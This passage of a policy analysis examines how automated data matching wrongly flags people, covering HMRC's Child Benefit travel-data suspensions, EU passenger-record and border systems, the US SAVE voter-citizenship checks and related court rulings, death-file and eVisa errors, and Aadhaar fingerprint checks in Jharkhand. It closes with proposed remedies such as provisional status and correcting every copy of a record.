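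The PAYE check still can't help people who are self-employed or living on benefits, who make up most cases, according to The Detail. They have to send bank statements and return tickets to prove that they live in the UK, but someone who never took the flight has no return ticket.

HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July and closed about 650. Marks reported that almost half of those 650 claimants were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout, and attributed the earlier result partly to cases that HMRC now excludes. Excluding the 5,327 people cleared through PAYE, about 49% of first-rollout cases were ineligible, based on the auditors' figures. HMRC has therefore not yet shown that the new process selects people better, apart from the effect of the PAYE check. The first 650 cases may also be unrepresentative, since HMRC closed eligible cases sooner than ineligible ones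 in the first rollout. The clearer improvement is that eligible people who reply in time no longer lose their payments during the enquiry.

Large projected savings support the scheme. Based on the pilot, HMRC forecast savings of £366 million over five years from finding about 75,000 ineligible claims. That is about £73 million a year, far more than the £10 million to £30 million it had first thought it was losing, although that estimate left out losses in later years. Together with some smaller checks, HMRC expected to save £389 million at a cost of £28 million, or about £14 for every £1 spent. The government usually expects at least £3. Even if the savings halved and the cost stayed the same, the return would be about £7, so HMRC could afford to check cases more carefully. These calculations don't include the cost to families of wrong suspensions.

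In September 2026 Marks told MPs that he expected the savings to fall below the £350 million estimated in the 2024 Budget. To make up part of the difference, HMRC was talking to the Home Office about searching a longer period for people who had left the country. Marks promised to exclude absences from before the claim began and to prevent HMRC from investigating people twice for the same risk. These safeguards would address some of the errors of 2025. But Pilbrow's holiday took place during his claim, so a longer search could flag more trips like his unless HMRC also checks that the claimant stayed abroad.

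### The EU court's passenger-records ruling

The EU has stricter rules for passenger data that police use to look for terrorists and serious criminals. Under the Passenger Name Record Directive, airlines send booking details to a unit in each member state. The unit compares them with police databases and with criteria for suspicious travel, such as an unusual route.

In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. The court noted European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019 showing that officials found at least five out of six of the software's matches to be false. This share is higher than the 61% in HMRC's first rollout, but officials must reject false matches before the unit passes results to the police, so a false match need not harm the passenger. HMRC's claimants lost their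 money before officials rejected the false flags.

The directive calls this step individual review "by non-automated means". The court required member states to give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for deciding whether a match is genuine, and to keep records so that others can check the reviews. When the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities should prefer the reviewer's result. The ruling doesn't guarantee that reviewers are right, and the five-in-six figure doesn't show how many dangerous passengers the software or the reviewers missed.

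The directive also requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". The court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention and review. It was also concerned that nobody might be able to explain why such a system had matched a person, making the result harder to challenge. Like the French rule on algorithms that revise themselves, this ban doesn't clearly cover a model that an agency trains once and then freezes, though the court's concern about explanation would still apply.

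A passenger must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and the software work to decide whether to go to court. The authorities don't have to show her the criteria before then. In court, the judge must be able to examine them, and so must the passenger unless this would threaten state security. The court also treated the directive's list of purposes as complete, so an EU country could not use these records to search for benefit claimants who had moved abroad.

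### How the Entry/Exit System counts overstays

HMRC took a missing record of a return journey as evidence that someone had stayed abroad. The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) can lead to the opposite mistake, where a missing exit record is taken as evidence that a visitor never left. The system records when and where non-EU visitors on short stays enter and leave the Schengen area, the group of European countries without routine checks at their shared borders. It also stores the visitors' facial images and fingerprints.

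Most of these visitors may spend up to 90 days there in any 180-day period. For each day of a stay, the system counts the days the visitor has spent inside during the 180 days ending on that day, including days of arrival and departure. A visitor who arrives on 1 March and leaves on 30 April has used 61 days. If she returns on 1 July, she has 29 days left and must leave by 29 July.

Suppose the border post didn't record her departure on 30 April. The system will count her as present throughout May and reach 90 days on 29 May. The next day, while she is at home, it will add her to its list of overstayers, which national authorities can consult. The calculation is correct, as it was when Marsh's agency added two sets of wages, but the system lacks the record of her departure.

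The visitor can give a border guard credible evidence that she left, such as a ticket or proof that she was somewhere else. She can also ask any country using the system to correct her record and should receive a reply within 45 days. If an authority refuses, it has to explain why and tell her how to challenge the refusal. She has good reason to act, because the system normally keeps records for three years after an exit, but if no exit is on file, it keeps them for five years after the authorised stay expires. But she may not learn of the mistake until she next travels.

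The EES started on 12 October 2025, and countries introduced it gradually before the deadline for full operation on 10 April 2026. Under that timetable, it should be in normal use at external borders by December 2026. Early complaints were mostly about queues. Portugal suspended the system at Lisbon airport for three months from the end of December 2025, after passengers had waited for hours. Such gaps in coverage make missing exit records more likely, because a visitor might enter through an airport that uses the system and leave through one that doesn't. Border guards continued to stamp passports during the rollout, which gave travellers separate proof of when they had crossed.

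The number of people on the list of supposed overstayers is a poor measure of how many visitors overstayed. An auditor could test the list by taking a random sample of the people on it and looking for evidence that they had left, such as later entries into other countries.

### How ETIAS sends hits to officials

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) is designed to check visa-exempt visitors before they travel. The applicant fills in an online form, and software compares her answers with EU and international databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. These indicators describe groups of travellers whom the authorities associate with security, illegal immigration or health risks. If the software finds no match, it issues the authorisation without an official looking at the form.

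A possible match, called a hit, goes first to a central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency. Staff there have up to 12 hours to check whether the record concerns the applicant. They clear a false match, such as another person with the same name, and send a confirmed or doubtful one to the national unit of the country responsible. That unit decides whether to grant the authorisation, normally within 96 hours of the application, or later if it needs more information or an interview. It must assess each case individually and can't refuse someone automatically for fitting a risk indicator.

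This arrangement has officials review the cases where the software is most likely to hurt someone, and lets ordinary applications through quickly. Its success depends on whether the second official has better evidence than the first, for the reasons given in the research on reviewers. A refused applicant can appeal in the country that refused them, under its law, which may mean finding a lawyer abroad over a holiday.

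The EU planned to open ETIAS in the last quarter of 2026. During a transitional period of at least six months, travellers without an authorisation could still enter if they met the other conditions. Even if ETIAS opened on schedule, December 2026 would be too early to judge how often its officials wrongly refuse people.

ETIAS will also search the EES for past overstays, so a visitor whose exit went unrecorded could get a hit when she applies for a later trip. One country's border post would have caused the mistake, and after Frontex confirmed that the record was hers, a second country would decide whether to let her travel. Frontex could do its job properly and still pass the error on, because it would check only whose record it was.

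### Who is responsible when agencies share travel data

The work was divided the same way in the Child Benefit case. The Home Office matched the records and warned HMRC that travel data could not settle where someone lived. HMRC decided what to do with the matches. A board led by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury examined whether the data sharing was lawful and proportionate, but it did not oversee HMRC's enquiries.

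HMRC had no duty to tell the Home Office or the board about changes to its process after the pilot, and it did not tell the board that it was about to drop the PAYE check. The board told the auditors that it would expect to hear of major changes like this, and has since introduced an annual check. According to The Detail, an internal HMRC report described the exchange of data as working "as expected and agreed". The exchange itself may have been working as agreed while thousands of eligible families were losing payments.

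An MP pointed out, in a question answered by the Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) in *Child Benefit*, that HMRC's data protection assessment had provided for weekly meetings to identify problems. Another MP asked whether anyone had raised the wrongful suspensions through this weekly feedback. Tomlinson replied that the arrangements were in place, but that HMRC did not routinely publish such information. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Home Office learned of the errors before the newspapers did.

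HMRC is responsible for most of what went wrong. It chose to stop the payments, it had PAYE records that could have prevented many of the errors, and the Home Office had warned it about the data. It could also have ended the practice sooner. As with the traffic penalties, the body that acted is best placed to correct the individual's case.

But HMRC could not correct the travel records. If it restores the Belfast mother's payments but the Home Office still has no record of her return, another department could draw the same wrong conclusion from the same data. HMRC has already shared its experience with the Department for Work and Pensions, which is considering using travel data for the benefits it administers. As with the American student records, people who know the individual may have no part in a decision that starts with a bulk search.

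The Home Office, as the supplier, could therefore have to state with each match which dates it had searched, whether anyone had confirmed that the passenger boarded, and which return routes were missing from its data. In the Belfast mother's case, this would have shown that the data did not cover a return through Dublin. The agency acting on the matches could be required to report the share that proved wrong, by region and type of journey, and the Home Office could stop supplying a category of match when that share passed an agreed limit. With a limit of 75% for Northern Ireland, HMRC would have lost access to those matches long before it had investigated all 826 people.

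## Identity and citizenship records

If the Home Office has no record that a traveller came home, any department that uses its data may conclude that she lives abroad. A mistake in an identity record spreads further, because most agencies, and many banks and employers, rely on the office that keeps the records of births, deaths or citizenship to establish who a person is. If that office wrongly listed someone as dead, she could lose her benefit, her bank account and her job, even though every organisation involved had read the record correctly.

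Dana Marsh would also find this error harder to dispute than the warehouse wages. She could dispute the wages by showing her passport and explaining that the second job belonged to someone else. But an official whose screen shows that Marsh died in March has reason to suspect that the woman with the passport is an impostor. Marsh has to prove who she is before anyone will correct the record, and many ways of proving it depend on the same record.

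### How SAVE came to search whole voter rolls

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a data system that benefits agencies have long used to check immigrants' status. States have used it to check voters since 2005. Until 2025, a state needed the person's immigration number, which voter registration forms don't ask for and people born in the US don't have. States also had to search for one person at a time.

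In March 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give states free access to systems for checking voters' citizenship. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), DHS then made three major changes to SAVE, its system for checking citizenship. It added the records of natural-born citizens, connected SAVE to Social Security files, and let states search in bulk. DHS signed the agreement with the Social Security Administration on 15 May and launched the new version a week later. An investigation by The Texas Tribune and ProPublica reported that a manager said on a recorded call that his team had tested and deployed it in two weeks. By September, Texas had uploaded its entire list of more than 18 million voters.

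### The order of the searches

US Solicitor General Sauer (2026) described the procedure when he defended SAVE in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*.

| Step | What happens | How a citizen can fail it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upload | The state enters a name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number, or an immigration number | A clerk mistypes a digit |
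| Social Security files | The software checks whether the details match a living citizen | The file still shows her status from before she became a citizen |
| 16 other federal systems | The software searches them if the Social Security details matched and it has an immigration number for her | Nobody can find her number |
| Manual review | An analyst searches further, on paper if necessary | She never had a citizenship certificate |
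| Return to the state | SAVE tells the state to ask the voter for proof | The letter goes to an old address |

The order matters most for naturalised citizens. Immigrants often get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and the Social Security file may not record the change. DHS has the naturalisation record, but in December 2025 a DHS employee told Missouri officials that the software couldn't always find the immigration number it needed to search some of the department's most accurate citizenship records.

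Children who become citizens through their parents are even harder to identify. Anthony Nel was born in South Africa, moved to Texas at eight and became a citizen as a teenager when his parents did. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* cites the agency's fact sheet, which says SAVE may be unable to confirm people like him if they have no certificate and Social Security doesn't list them as citizens.

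It is unclear how many of the early flags an analyst reviewed. NPR also quotes an October 2025 assessment in which DHS acknowledged that searches by Social Security number did not allow a second or third step of review. Sauer's account, written 11 months later, includes both steps, so DHS may have changed the procedure in between. According to IBTimes UK's *We Will Find You*, a whistle-blower alleged that staff had a quota of 40 people a day. That would leave 12 minutes per person in an eight-hour day, which is enough to search a database but probably not to retrieve a paper file.

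### What the counties did with the flags

Missouri used SAVE to check about 6,000 voters it already had some reason to doubt. In November 2025 it sent counties the names that SAVE had flagged and told them to block these people from voting while the state checked further. Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, received 74 names. The second was a man her own staff had helped register at his naturalisation ceremony. The election board in the city of St. Louis left its voters' status unchanged on its lawyer's advice, and about 70 clerks from both parties complained to the speaker of the state's House. In January the state sent shorter lists and told counties to restore everyone whose name it had dropped.

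Texas sent 2,724 flags to 177 counties without first comparing them with the files of the state's Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences and is supposed to see proof of citizenship from anyone who registers to vote there. Potter County asked the department and quickly cleared three of its nine flagged voters. Many counties only posted letters giving voters 30 days to prove their citizenship. If a voter didn't do so in time, state law required the county to cancel the registration. Denton County removed a voter named Nel, who had a passport but didn't reply in time. He later showed the passport at the county office and voted in the 2026 primary.

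The Missouri clerks were able to resist a central instruction because they recognised their neighbours' names, which is unlikely to happen in a county with a million voters. Robodebt's caseworkers might have resisted in a similar way if the software had not removed their role. In Texas, a citizen's registration depended on where she lived, because a clerk in Anderson County gave people "many chances" while others followed the 30-day rule.

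### Flags, false flags and the official accuracy rate

DHS reported in April 2026 that states had run more than 60 million voters through SAVE, which had flagged 21,000 as potential noncitizens, according to NPR's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (2026). By September the totals were 65 million and 28,635. SAVE flagged about 0.04% of the voters it checked. The rate is low mainly because few noncitizens register, and it doesn't measure how many of the flagged people were citizens.

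Several local figures address that question, but they measure different things.

| Place | Voters flagged | Later found to be citizens | Limits of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 (81%) | Some of the other 133 may also be citizens |
| Texas | 2,724 | About 20% | Leaves out citizens who never replied |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 14 (17%) | 56 others lost their registration without replying |
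| Travis County, Texas | 97 | 11 (11%) | Counts only people with proof at the licence department |

The St. Louis County figure comes from an early version of SAVE, before DHS added passport records, and from a group of voters the state chose because it doubted them. It may overstate the share for a whole electorate. The Texas figure covers more people but is a minimum. Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) takes it from the state's press release.

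In Denton County, 14 of the 84 flagged voters proved their citizenship, and another 14 had stated on their registration forms that they weren't citizens. The remaining 56, including Nel, did not reply in time. Counting Nel, at least 15 of the flags were false (18%), but because of the missing replies the total could be as high as 70 (83%).

Reports also give two higher figures for Travis County. According to NPR, county officials found that a quarter of the flagged voters had registered at the licence department, which should have seen their documents but may have registered some people in error. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the federal judge who ruled against SAVE cited testimony that a quarter had already proved their citizenship. Another Washington Times article cites the county's complaint to DHS, which puts the number at 65 of the 97. The safest minimum is 11, because the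 county obtained that figure from the department's records.

The official accuracy rate is much higher, at 98% in 2025, down from 99% the year before. DHS also lowered its target from 99% to 97%. But The Washington Times explains that the rate measures only how often employees reached the right answer in manual checks. It therefore leaves out wrong results that no analyst examined. The rate can also be high when many noncitizen labels are wrong. Suppose analysts check 10,000 people and label 400 of them noncitizens. If 200 of those 400 are actually citizens and the analysts make no other mistakes, they are 98% accurate, but half of their noncitizen labels are wrong.

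Voters whose citizenship SAVE can't determine get little attention. According to ProPublica, by late August 2025 SAVE had confirmed 96.3% of voters as citizens and identified 0.04% as noncitizens. It couldn't find another 3.1%, or needed more information about them. That is about a million people if states had checked about 33 million voters by then, roughly the total DHS gave a month later. The states' agreements with DHS required them to investigate these voters further and, if that failed, to ask the voters for proof of citizenship.

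### The government's case for SAVE

Federal law requires states to keep their voter rolls accurate and requires DHS to respond when states ask about someone's citizenship. Five states had sued because the old version of DHS's citizenship-checking system couldn't answer most of their requests. Sauer argued that the new version only does the job Congress assigned. The new version also found people who shouldn't have been on the rolls, including 14 in Denton County whom election workers had registered by mistake.

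For most voters, a database search is also less trouble than having to show proof of citizenship. A survey cited by NPR found that 7% of adult citizens in Texas lack easy access to documents proving their citizenship. If the same share applied to the state's 18 million registered voters, about 1.3 million of them would have difficulty providing those documents. SAVE flagged 2,724 voters as possible noncitizens. In 2019, Texas had searched for noncitizens using its own data and listed about 95,000 voters, many of them naturalised citizens.

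Sauer replied to the complaints about errors by saying that SAVE never reports that someone is not a citizen, only that it can't confirm citizenship, and that the state decides what to do. That is hard to reconcile with the August 2025 results, which counted noncitizens separately from people SAVE couldn't identify. DHS also acts on the flags itself. By March 2026 it had referred more than 20,000 names to its investigators, and falsely claiming citizenship to register is a crime.

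Leaving the decision to the states also let each office leave the checking to the next. Texas's secretary of state hadn't reviewed the flags because, her spokesperson said, her office isn't an investigative agency. She told counties to investigate, and many of them asked the flagged voters.

### SAVE in the courts

The League of Women Voters and other groups sued in September 2025. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan at first refused to block the system because the groups hadn't shown irreparable harm. By June 2026, states had cancelled some League members' registrations, and on 22 June she set aside the new version. She held that it broke the Social Security Act's limits on disclosing records, the Privacy Act and the law on how agencies make decisions. DHS had launched it without the public notice and comment period that the Privacy Act requires, and had used citizenship data that officials "knew to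 be unreliable".

DHS switched off the new features. Two weeks later a federal court in Florida ordered it to restore them for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio, which had settled their own lawsuit on that condition. On 4 September an appeals court voted two to one against suspending Sooknanan's ruling. The Supreme Court suspended it on 25 September without deciding whether SAVE is lawful. Every participating state could then use SAVE again while the appeal continued. Federal law bans states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election, but the majority noted that the law still permits individual inquiries, which the ruling had obstructed. Justice Jackson, dissenting with two others, objected that the majority hadn't considered the harm to recently naturalised citizens.

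SAVE had little effect on the November elections because of the 90-day ban, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026). But the government also compiled separate lists. Reuters' *How Trump’s noncitizen voter lists could affect the midterms* (2026) reports that investigators obtained voter data from at least 47 states and matched it against government databases, often using little more than names and addresses. In Nevada, DHS cut nearly 16,000 flags to 185 potential matches. The Justice Department sent California a list of 20,000 "likely" noncitizens and warned election workers that they could be prosecuted for counting those people's ballots. Experts at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that 42% of the names on that list weren't on the state's current roll.

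In October, Sooknanan struck down the Justice Department's policy of collecting state rolls and telling states whom to remove, and the department appealed. The night before the election, another judge ruled that neither department had legal authority to send such lists to election officials. Joffe-Block (2026) reports in *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue* that the government dropped its case against California soon afterwards but kept its subpoenas to county officials in force. Dropping the case also cancelled hearings that would have tested the list's accuracy. As of mid-November, the Supreme Court's order still allowed states to use SAVE, and the 90-day ban no longer blocked mass removals.

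### Living immigrants in the death records

The Social Security Administration also keeps the main US file of deaths, which banks and other agencies consult to stop fraud. In April 2025 The New York Times reported that the agency had added more than 6,000 living immigrants to it. Many had received their Social Security numbers lawfully, under a temporary permission to stay that the Trump administration had since revoked. Officials hoped that losing access to work and banking would make them leave the country. The White House said the people had criminal records or links to terrorism.

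The officials knew that these people were alive, so this was not a data-matching error. They used the death file because so many organisations act on it without checking it. The Washington Post reported that the agency removed Greg Pearre, a senior technology official, from his office after he objected to the plan. His objection didn't stop the plan because the agency could carry it out without him.

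The agency already had a procedure for people it had listed as dead by accident, which requires them to bring identification to a local office. That works for a pensioner who was listed because a funeral director mistyped a number, but an immigrant who has just lost her permission to stay may fear arrest at a government building. SAVE gives states the same death records and had identified more than 330,000 registered voters as dead by March 2026, so an accidental entry could also prevent a living citizen from voting.

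### Britain's digital-only immigration status

Britain has replaced most physical residence permits with an online record, the eVisa. A migrant who wants to rent a flat logs in to her Home Office account and gets a code, which the landlord enters on a government website to see her status. She can't lose the record, a forger can't easily copy it, and the landlord sees any change at once. But she has nothing else to show if she can't log in, the website fails or the record is wrong. In 2024 The Guardian reported on leaked documents showing that a Home Office immigration database listed more than 76,000 people with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status.

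People can also lose the benefit of a right because they cannot prove they have it. Under section 3C of the Immigration Act 1971, a migrant who applies to extend her stay before it expires keeps her existing rights until the Home Office decides. Cecilia Adjei, a healthcare worker in that position, could not prove it, and her employer suspended her. In June 2024 the High Court ruled that the Home Office had acted unlawfully by not giving such people digital proof of their status.

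### Fingerprint checks in Jharkhand

Aadhaar, India's national identity number, is linked to a person's fingerprints and iris scans. The state of Jharkhand began requiring people to confirm their identity by fingerprint before they could collect subsidised grain. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested this requirement in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* by randomly choosing which areas introduced the checks first. The trial covered about 15 million people.

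The identity checks did not reduce the amount of grain that went missing before it reached the people entitled to it, possibly because a shopkeeper could confirm a customer's identity and still give her less than her ration. People who had not previously registered an Aadhaar number lost 10% of their benefits. That loss can be easy to miss in an average, because if one person in five had no registered number, it would lower the average for everyone by only 2%.

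Later, the state used the records of these transactions to calculate how much grain each shop should still have, and sent it less. Much less grain then went missing, but people also received less. Shops that had already sold grain illegally no longer had the stock the records showed, so some of their customers went short. The researchers hadn't randomised this stage, so its results are weaker evidence than the trial's. The reform probably saved public money, but part of the saving came from entitled families receiving less grain.

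### Another way to prove identity, and rights during the dispute

These cases suggest three remedies. One is to let people prove their case without relying on the disputed record. When India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar for welfare in 2018, it accepted the government's assurance that entitled people would not lose benefits over a failed fingerprint check, because they could identify themselves in another way. A paper document can be forged or out of date, so an agency might accept it for a month's grain or rent while an official checks it, but require stronger evidence before granting a passport.

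Provisional status would let a person keep her existing rights while a dispute is open. In Denton County, the 56 voters who didn't reply would have stayed registered while officials looked for their passports, naturalisation files and licence records. American polling stations already use provisional ballots to avoid counting ineligible votes, which can't be removed once counted. Officials set these ballots aside and count them only after confirming that the voter was eligible. The risk is also small, because more than half of the flagged voters in Texas appear to have been inactive and never to have voted. To stop an agency from leaving a dispute open, the law could make a flag lapse after 90 days unless an official has found evidence against the person.

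An agency that corrects a record could also be required to correct every copy. DHS would need to keep a list of everyone who received each result, send them the correction and have them confirm what they had changed. In November 2025 it sent corrected results to five states. It would also have to send corrections to its own investigators, because otherwise they might still suspect a citizen who had been allowed to vote again.

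An error can recur if agencies correct only their copies of a record and not the original. Denton County accepted Nel's passport as proof of citizenship, but it can't change his Social Security file. If that file still doesn't show him as a citizen and the software fails to find his passport record, the next bulk search could flag him again. With his consent, the county could send its evidence to the Social Security Administration so that he has to prove his citizenship only once.
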